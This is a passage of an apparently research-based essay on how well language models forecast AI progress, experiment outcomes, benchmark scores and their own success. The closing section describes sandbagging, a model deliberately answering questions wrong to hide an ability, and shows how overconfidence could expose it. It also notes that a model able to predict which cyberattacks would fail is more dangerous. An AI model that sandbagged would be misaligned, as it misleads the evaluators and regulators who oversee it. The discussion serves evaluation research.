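### A comparison with people

Wu and colleagues also compared people with a model on 100 AI events. The people answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions correctly, and the model answered 52.5% correctly. This gap suggests that the outcomes are more predictable than the models' scores indicate.

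However, the model was GPT-4o, which has the earliest cutoff of the six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about six points higher than GPT-4o on CUSP's full set of AI yes/no questions, so a newer model might have narrowed the gap. The people also had access to more recent information. GPT-4o wrote the questions from finished papers, so people answered them after the results were public. Someone who follows AI could remember roughly how high a benchmark score had climbed by a given month, while GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. A fair test would give both sides the same information or question both before the outcome is known.

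### Do models predict advances too late?

Each of the six models in CUSP predicted dates that were too late on average. This is the study's most directly relevant finding for AI timelines. The errors below cover all events.

| Model | Average predicted date | Mean error (months) | Median error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | July 2025 | +4.9 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2026 | +15.7 | +17 |
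| GPT-5.4 | August 2026 | +17.4 | +14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | August 2026 | +17.9 | +13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2027 | +27.5 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | February 2028 | +35.9 | +26 |

The wording of the questions may have added to some of these errors. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the model has to give a date "in the future". A model that takes this literally will give too late a date for every event from before its cutoff, and GPT-5.4 faced many of those. The wording can't explain the results for Llama and GPT-4o, whose 2023 cutoffs came before all the events.

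The larger problem is the sampling bias described in the introduction, which arises because all of CUSP's date questions are about advances that had already happened. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for CUSP's end date.

Suppose a certain kind of advance is equally likely to arrive in any month from January 2025 to December 2028, and nobody can predict the date more precisely. A calibrated forecaster always predicts the median, December 2026, and the average error over all 48 months is close to zero. But if researchers include only the advances that arrived by March 2026, the average arrival date is August 2025, so the forecasts appear to be 16 months too late on average.

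| Forecaster | Mean error (months) | Within 12 months of the true date | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster in the example | +16 | 27% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +15.7 | 31% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | +17.4 | 33% | 0.24 |

The close match is partly luck, since a different range of years would give different figures, and it doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are calibrated. But an unbiased forecaster could make similar errors, so theirs are not evidence that models expect AI to progress too slowly.

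GPT-4o's error is harder to explain in this way. If the same kind of example starts in January 2024 and covers CUSP's 27 months of events, a calibrated forecaster would look 36 months late only if the advances were spread over about 100 months, or more than eight years. Only about a quarter of them would then have arrived by March 2026. That may be true of hard problems in chemistry, but it seems less likely for AI benchmarks, where an impressive score is often ordinary a year later.

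The date errors and the yes/no answers together provide better evidence of a fault, because they contradict each other. CUSP pairs every original yes/no question with a date question about the same result. GPT-5.4's median date was 14 months late, so at least half of its dates fell after the month in which the advance arrived. Yet it answered "yes" to 63.5% of the questions about whether the advance would arrive by that month. In at least 13% of cases, then, it must have answered "yes" and also given a date after that month. By the same reasoning, Llama did this in at least 43% of cases.

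For example, DeepSeek R1 was asked whether a system of limited size would reach certain scores on three benchmarks by August 2025, and it answered "yes" with 70% confidence. When asked for the date, it answered July 2026, also with 70% confidence. The model GLM-4.5 reached the scores in August 2025. Wu and colleagues present this as a case where R1 anticipated the advance but got its timing wrong. However, R1's two answers are inconsistent with each other.

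Unlike the late dates, these contradictions can't result from how researchers chose the events. They matter in practice because someone who asks "will it happen by August?" may get a very different impression from someone who asks "when will it happen?"

### Forecasts made in advance

Fixing questions in advance avoids the sampling bias. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues began collecting such questions in the CUSP Time Capsule. The questions cover subjects from the next Nobel Prize in Physics to global carbon dioxide emissions, and several are about AI benchmarks.

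One of the benchmarks is OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld test of computer use. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026 and passed 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Nobody knew the outcome when the models answered, so this is better evidence that the models predict dates that are too late than all the date errors in the main study. But it is a single case, and the first results to arrive tend to be those where AI moved faster than expected.

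Part of the rise may have come from a change in how Anthropic ran the test. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored above 83%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that it was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes it as a "modest but tangible improvement" on the previous version. According to Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, Anthropic had used a revised harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

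Another tracker, gentic.news, lists the older Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.8% after Anthropic fixed a zoom tool in the harness and raised the limit on the model's output per turn. If that figure is right, the older model was also 0.2 points below 83% under the new conditions. The six models had to forecast from 79.6%, which may have understated what existing systems could do.

The target was reached under official conditions soon afterwards. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the benchmark team's verified results from 7 August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. The doubt is therefore about whether May is the right date, and so how late the forecasts were.

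Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, gives a general form of the difficulty. He writes a benchmark score as

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *p* the procedure for running the test, *r* the computing resources the model may use, *j* the method of grading and *ε* random error. The function *h* changes with each version of the benchmark. Someone who forecasts a score has to predict all of these, though usually only *θ* is of interest. For OSWorld-Verified, *p* and *r* both seem to have changed within weeks of the forecast.

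A new version can also change the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and its enlarged set of tasks. He estimated that a twofold difference between two systems' time horizons on the old set would become a difference of about 2.3 times on the enlarged set. A model that predicted the old measure perfectly would therefore seem to underestimate progress on the new one.

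The same care applies to the Time Capsule's numerical forecasts, the first of which were for October 2026. They cover Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMMLU (exam questions in many languages).

| Forecast for October 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | GPQA Diamond | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
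| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 71% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 69.5% | 96% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 71% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 75% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

The July revision came too early to score these forecasts. Scoring them requires the best results as of October, measured under the same conditions as April's. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, all six models would have forecast too little progress if the record is above 68%, and too much if it is below 59%. With tools, the corresponding thresholds are 75% and 68%.

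GPT-5.4's forecast of 63% without tools will be more accurate than assuming no change from 56.8% if the record is above 59.9%, the midpoint of the two figures. The other two benchmarks are a weaker test of judgement because scores on both were already close to 100% in April, and the six forecasts differ by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.9 on MMMLU.

Some models forecast that a record score would fall, which is impossible. DeepSeek R1 forecast that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later. For the best score with tools, gpt-oss-20b forecast 75% in October 2026 and 73% in April 2027. Four of the 24 series of forecasts (one for each model on each measure) contain a fall of this kind. None of the series from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama or GPT-4o contains one.

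## Predicting whether a machine-learning idea will work

The questions in CUSP came from finished papers. Researchers more often need to forecast whether an untried idea will work, such as whether a change to the training procedure will improve results. AI agents can propose such ideas in seconds, but testing one can take hours or weeks of computing time. A model that could predict which ideas will work would save much of that time and speed up AI research.

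The same skill matters to people who forecast AI progress. Some of them simulate how fast research will go once AI does most of it, and their forecasts depend heavily on research taste (the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that forecasters have so far set its value in these simulations by expert judgement.

### 288 ideas with known results

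In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues compared models' predictions about machine-learning ideas with the results of running them. They took eight old contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and started each from a working program with a middling score. For each program, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes, then two further changes to each of the four new versions. Each model also wrote the code for its own changes. This gave 288 ideas, of which 269 remained after Bansal and colleagues dropped failed runs and unusable predictions.

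Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the new code. The contests use different scales, so Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the changes in that contest. A change of +1σ is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of results.

In a contest to identify dog breeds from photographs, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The change improved the score by 1.00σ, but Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of 1.29σ and Kimi K3 one of 0.17σ.

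Opus 5.5 was nonetheless the most accurate of the five models overall.

| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | R² divided by slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

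R² is the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If predictions and outcomes both follow a normal distribution, the idea that a model ranks highest achieves on average a fraction √*R*² of the best idea's gain. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, so even a mediocre predictor would be useful to someone with many ideas and little computing time.

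The models' accuracy at predicting direction is less impressive than it looks. Bansal and colleagues wanted a mix of good and bad results, so they asked for ideas that would improve the score in half the cases and for plausible ideas that would worsen it in the other half. The proposers succeeded about 74% of the time, averaged over the three models and both instructions. Someone who knew only whether an idea was meant to help would therefore have predicted the direction about as accurately as GPT-6 Astra (76%), and more accurately than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The predictors did not see the instruction, but they may have recognised some of the ideas that were meant to fail. In ordinary research every idea is meant to help, so predicting which ones will is probably harder.

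Accuracy also varied widely by contest. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one contest to 0.02 on another. With only about 34 ideas per contest, a few large score changes can shift these figures a lot. In a contest about requests for free pizza, for example, Fable 5.1 added a data column called "giver_username_if_known" and the score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted 2.96σ. Judging by its name, the column apparently records who bought the pizza, which would nearly reveal whether a request succeeded. Noticing this is useful, but it is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 knows which methods work.

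The models may also have made some of the predictions from memory. All eight contests are old and have public leaderboards, so the training data may include discussions of what worked.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² hardly changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

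Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about others'. They compared each model's prediction for its own idea with the other four models' predictions for the same idea, adjusting for the model's general optimism. Models rated their own ideas only 0.01σ higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.06 to +0.08), which rules out a large self-preference on tasks like these.

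### Do models underestimate large changes?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They plotted predicted changes against actual changes and fitted a straight line. For Opus 5.5 the line has a slope of 0.61, so when an idea improved the score by 2σ, it typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ.

This line groups ideas by outcome, which makes even a calibrated forecaster look too cautious, as with the milestones in the introduction. Suppose a forecaster predicts +1 for half of all ideas and −1 for the rest, and luck then raises or lowers each result by 1 with equal probability. Ideas predicted at +1 end at +2 or 0, averaging +1, and ideas predicted at −1 end at 0 or −2, averaging −1, so the forecaster is calibrated. Here are the same ideas grouped by outcome.

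| Actual change | Share of ideas | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 25% | +1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −2 | 25% | −1 |

The forecaster seems to underestimate every large change by half. The slope is 0.5 only because nobody can predict the luck.

To find out whether predictions are the right size, one has to turn the regression round and ask what happens on average after a given prediction. With *P* for the predicted change and *A* for the actual one, the published slope is

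*b* = Cov(*P*, *A*) / Var(*A*)

and the share of common variation is

*R*² = Cov(*P*, *A*)² / (Var(*P*) Var(*A*)).

Dividing the second by the first gives the slope of the reverse regression, of outcomes on predictions:

*R*² / *b* = Cov(*P*, *A*) / Var(*P*).

A calibrated forecaster would have a reverse slope of 1. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of one unit, the average result is about 0.8 units. Its predictions are too large, as are those of the other four models, which have reverse slopes from 0.62 to 0.72.

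These reverse slopes were calculated from the published figures, not measured separately. The calculation assumes that R² and the slope come from the same least-squares fit to the same ideas, and that a straight line describes the relation reasonably well. Rounding in the published figures alone means the reverse slope for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.82. If the 269 ideas were independent, the standard error would be about 0.05, too small to explain why the slope differs from 1. But many of the ideas build on the same programs, and a few extreme results could change the slope, so the real uncertainty is larger. The slope could also differ for a set of ideas that were all meant to help.

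Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of each measured change comes from random variation in training. This flattens their line, but it does not bias the reverse slope as long as the variation is unrelated to the predictions.

Both slopes describe the data correctly. The models usually underestimated the size of large changes, but when they predicted a large change, the actual change was usually smaller. The second fact matters more to someone deciding whether to run an experiment, because they know only the prediction. If Opus 5.5 predicts +2σ, the best guess from these figures is an actual change of about +1.6σ.

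### Choosing the better of two ideas

In an earlier line of work, models choose between two ideas instead of predicting a number. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. They counted the method that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better idea. They trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs with at least one idea from after its knowledge cutoff. It chose correctly 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better.

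Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes this hard to judge. They showed each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25% rather than 50%. A model that was right 72% of the time in each order, with independent errors, would score 52%. The untrained models may therefore have had some skill that they applied inconsistently. The gain from training is still large, since the trained system was scored the same way.

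The comparison with people is much smaller. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27 (60.0%), but this favors the humans because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to identify the best researchers. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgement, so the result shows that quick expert guesses about these pairs are poor, but not that the system would beat a researcher who had spent a week on the problem.

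A system trained on published papers could also learn what winning papers look like instead of which ideas work. Wen and colleagues used a model to suggest 289 superficial differences between winners and losers, such as more complicated mathematics. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when such a difference pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it did not, so it seems to use these cues without relying on them entirely. They also tested it on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which cannot have leaked into the training data. It got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time.

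Later studies also find that models have some skill at this. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that small models with special training match or beat the leading general ones. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 18,438 pairs of programs for data-science tasks. Models given a checked analysis of the data chose the better program 61.5% of the time. These percentages can't be compared with the 82% for Opus 5.5, because the share of easy cases differs between collections.

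### What helps, and how much time it saves

Bansal and colleagues gave the models they tested no records of earlier experiments on the task. Such records seem to help more than a better model does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gains from experiments it had not seen, and compared its ranking with the real one using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Giving the model records of earlier experiments raised the average correlation across five research settings from 0.51 to 0.77.

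Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one setting. The weakest model with records (0.64) ranked the experiments better than the strongest model without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum added only 0.04 to its score, while giving it records at low effort raised the score to 0.89.

Records from other projects also helped, but less, and they can mislead. One of the projects, Nanochat, already used a training method called Muon. Based on similar changes in other projects, most of which had helped, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help Nanochat by 0.018, but the variant hurt by 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 had predicted that it would hurt by 0.035, presumably because it took into account what Nanochat already used.

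Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an agent 24 hours to work on each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step the agent drafted 15 possible changes, and a model chose one to run. The model compared the changes in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, because Foster and colleagues had found forecasts of actual scores unreliable.

| How the agent chose the next change | Average score (1 = best published result) |
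|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By the model's judgement | 0.711 |
| By judgement after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

Choosing by judgement alone achieved about 40% of the gain from testing every candidate. Both guided agents reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. But even running all 15 candidates at every step raised the score by only 0.064, since better choices cannot make up for a shortage of good candidates.

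Models may also be worse at judging which experiments are worth running than at predicting their results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models read recent papers and propose 415 small experiments. The models set a threshold for success in each experiment, estimated the probability of reaching it, and ranked their proposals by how much each was worth pursuing. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the average success rate. Their rankings were less useful. A model's top choice matched that of three AI auditors in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. Two of the auditors were also among the models being tested, and none were human, so this is not yet evidence of what human researchers would value.

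Kanke also found that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave probabilities of success on these experiments that were too low on average, while GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high. But Opus 5.5 overstated the size of changes on the Kaggle tasks, so a correction worked out on one type of question may make forecasts on another type worse.

### From single experiments to the pace of the field

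A model that predicts single experiments well may still forecast the pace of AI progress badly. Choosing experiments only requires ranking ideas correctly, but forecasting progress also requires estimating the size of the gains, how many ideas people will try, and how the gains combine. If someone added up Opus 5.5's predictions for a hundred ideas, the random errors would mostly cancel, but a reverse slope of 0.8 would leave the total 25% too high. The combined gain may also be smaller than the sum of the individual gains, because a change that helps a weak program may do nothing for one that already includes a similar improvement. The number of ideas people try depends on money, chips and staff, which none of these studies asked models to forecast.

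GPT-5.4's results in CUSP fit this pattern, since it was good at picking the right technical approach but poor at dating results.

The experiments were also small. Bansal and colleagues stopped each run after 15 minutes, and the language models in Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiments had fewer than 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A leading company's largest training runs take months, and it cannot repeat them hundreds of times to collect records.

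*TasteVal* comes closest to linking the two. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight research problems and 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model under test designed the experiments, and a separate model wrote the code. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But how fast models are improving depends on what one measures:

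- The computing-time multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.
- The final score relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.
- The error in predicting the score of a single experiment has fallen slowly. On a sample of 1,173 experiments, models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

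When Jaffe and Sherburn put the fastest of these trends into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the three-month doubling will continue and will also hold for research on thousands of processors. It also assumes that models will get better at choosing problems, which *TasteVal* does not test, as quickly as they get better at designing experiments. There is some reason for doubt, because when Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 solutions for originality, it found none with a component that was new to the literature.

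They used a second simulation to find the conditions under which AI could keep speeding up AI research by itself. With their trend, it could do so under most of the assumptions they considered, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, it could do so only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

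## Predicting benchmark scores and a model's own success

Researchers who design a benchmark want to know roughly how current models will score on it, because a test that models always pass or always fail is of little use. A language model can estimate the score from a written description, before anyone has written the questions. It can also estimate its own chance of success before starting a task. The best models predict benchmark scores moderately well, but most models overestimate their own success.

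### Predicting a score from a description

In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 767 scores from papers published in 2023 and 2024, each showing how GPT-4 or GPT-4o did on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model wrote a description of each test, covering the task, data source, scoring, prompt type and anything that might make the test hard. Other models then predicted the score from the description. In one example, their system predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the word puzzles that callers answer live on a radio show, and 14% of those that listeners have a week to solve. GPT-4o actually solved 65% and 6%.

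A model could do well on this task just by finding or remembering the published score, so Park and colleagues removed dataset names and results from the descriptions. A manual check of 30 descriptions found none left. Their search tool also excluded both the paper that introduced the test and the paper that reported the score. When they tried GPT-5's built-in web search instead, about 70% of the papers that introduced the tests became identifiable.

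The descriptions may still leak the scores. The model that wrote them was given the score so that it could find the right result in the paper, and its account of what made a test hard may therefore hint at the score. Someone describing a benchmark that doesn't exist yet can't give such hints.

| Forecaster | Average error without search (points) | Average error with search (points) |
|---|---|---|
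| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | 21.4 |
| Always giving the average score | 21.4 | – |

Only GPT-5 did much better than always guessing the average score. Search helped it a little and made Qwen3-32B slightly worse. GPT-5 ran about three searches per question and Qwen3-32B fewer than one. GPT-5's gain may not reflect better judgement. Search lowered its error by 0.8 points on results from peer-reviewed papers but by only 0.1 on the rest, which Park and colleagues take as a hint that some answers leaked. The search tool did not exclude later papers, which often copy scores from earlier ones.

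The best check for remembered answers used 79 results from papers released in September 2025. GPT-5 made its predictions before search engines had indexed the papers, and its average error was again 14.0 points, against 25.5 for always predicting the average. So remembered answers cannot explain most of its accuracy. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) checks for memory differently, by having models estimate a missing score from a system's other scores, with either the real names or labels such as "Benchmark A". If accuracy drops without the real names, the model was relying partly on what it knew about them.

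Park and colleagues also asked six graduate students and a professor to predict 140 of the scores. They were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 12.3 for GPT-5. They had two or three minutes per question and, unlike GPT-5, could not search, so the comparison shows only that GPT-5 beats quick expert guesses.

These results are weak evidence of how well AI systems can forecast AI progress. In the main collection, GPT-5 predicted the scores of older models, whose strengths and weaknesses people had already written about, whereas a forecaster of AI progress has to predict the scores of models that don't exist yet. An error of 14 points is also large for this purpose, since the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only about 26 points in 2025.

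### Overconfidence and the ability to rank tasks

Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 predict its own average error in their study. It predicted 16.0 points and the actual figure was 14.7, so this one guess was slightly pessimistic. However, models usually overestimate their chance of success on individual tasks.

Overconfidence is a model's average estimate minus its actual success rate. Researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure whether the model can tell easy tasks from hard ones, which overconfidence does not show. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model solved had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

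Suppose two models each solve the first two of four tasks and fail the other two.

| Task | Outcome | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | solved | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | failed | 85% | 50% |
| 4 | failed | 80% | 50% |
| **Overconfidence** | | 37.5 points | 0 points |
| **AUROC** | | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A is badly overconfident but ranks the tasks perfectly. A user who learned from past results that it fails whenever its estimate is below 88% could still use the estimates to decide which tasks to give it. Model B's average estimate is exactly right, and its Brier score is better (0.25 against 0.34), but its estimates are useless for choosing between tasks.

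Real models can fail on both measures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small Qwen model set to choose its most likely output estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% before each of 64 simulated household tasks. Its success rate in the study was about 20%.

### Estimates on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. The prompt warned that a failure would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks they solved above tasks they failed (AUROC above 0.5). Stronger Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Barkan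 and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate, and models that can reason first may do better.

They also tested whether models would turn down work they couldn't do. A model received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. If its chance of success is *p*, accepting earns on average

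*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars.

An 80% estimated chance of success implies an expected gain of 60 cents, but if the real chance is 50%, the model earns nothing on average. All the models had solved the same half of the tasks and failed the other half, so perfect choices would have earned 50 cents per offer.

After each attempt the model learned whether it had succeeded. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most offers and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose because it was more cautious. Its ability to rank tasks, measured by AUROC, did not improve. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the main problem was the estimates. The experiment left out borderline tasks, which also occur in real work and are probably harder to judge.

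Experience didn't reliably help on longer tasks either. Ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began or after reviewing the finished code.

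| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after review | AUROC before work | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell good work from bad. They ranked tasks slightly worse after seeing it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Before the work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they varied too little to be of much use for ranking tasks. Asking several models does not solve the problem, because they make the same errors. All three gave the same verdict on 87% of tasks before starting, and only 13% of those shared verdicts were right.

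Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so the ranking didn't improve. A statistical correction fitted to past results removed far more of that model's error, but this kind of correction can only fix the average estimate, not a poor ranking.

Simple favouritism does not explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident whether the code was their own or another model's. In the Kaggle experiments, models showed almost no preference for their own research ideas.

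The wording of the question may matter more. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, the effort required, their ability and four other qualities. Ratings of effort or ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The best rating beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, but picking the best of seven after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

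### Small and large models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a leading open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, on terminal tasks, which a model does by typing commands into a computer. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on such tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, a model's average estimate is approximately its success rate plus its overconfidence.

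| Model | Success rate, TBLite | Average estimate, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 41 points |

The models' estimates of their own success differed much less than their results. GLM-5.2's solve rate on TBLite was 31 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its average estimate was only about six points higher. On one task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set, both models estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

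GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, and those of the two small models scored 0.30 to 0.40. Forecasting each model's average success rate for every task would have scored at most 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for the small models. So someone who had tested the models but knew nothing about the individual tasks could have made better forecasts than the models did.

### Why a model can overrate itself and underrate AI progress

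GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested in both studies. They overestimated their own success on coding tasks, yet in CUSP they dated AI advances too late on average. The way CUSP chose its events may explain some or all of the lateness.

A model can overestimate its own success while underestimating the field's progress because the two estimates depend on different information. To judge its own chances, a model has to foresee what will go wrong in a particular attempt. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the task only about 60% of the time, so a plan can look sound at every step and still fail often. To forecast the field, a model needs to know the current record and the rate of progress, and its training data may be out of date on both. For example, it could put its own score at 70% when it is really 50%, and expect the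 record to reach 65% next year when it already stands at 80%.

A record is also the best of many attempts by many teams. Qwen3.5-9B's average estimate of its success on TBLite was 80%, far above the 42% of single attempts that succeeded. But it solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so 80% would have been a slightly low forecast of its best result.

A model's overconfidence about its own success is therefore not a good reason to lower its forecasts of AI progress. Its benchmark forecasts may already be too low, so lowering them could make them less accurate.

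### Asking a model whether it has a dangerous capability

If a regulator asks a model whether it could break into a protected computer network, the answer is weak evidence either way. Qwen3.5-9B was as confident as GLM-5.2 about a task that only GLM-5.2 could do. Models also sometimes underestimate their abilities. When Kaddour and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 work that was three-quarters finished, its estimates of the chance of success averaged 17%, while the actual success rate was 27%.

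A model might also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence makes this easier to detect in tests. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions, expects to solve all of them, and aims for a score of 50. If it deliberately answers 50 randomly chosen questions wrong, it will get only about 35 right. The low score could reveal the sandbagging, but only if the testers have other evidence of what the model can do. A sandbagging model that simply answers "no" to a question about its abilities produces no such score.

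A model's ability to predict its own failures can be dangerous. A failed cyberattack may alert the victim, so a model that can predict which attacks would fail, and avoid them, is a greater threat than an equally skilled model that can't. Barkan and colleagues recommend measuring this ability on dangerous tasks too, since their experiments used ordinary programming tasks.

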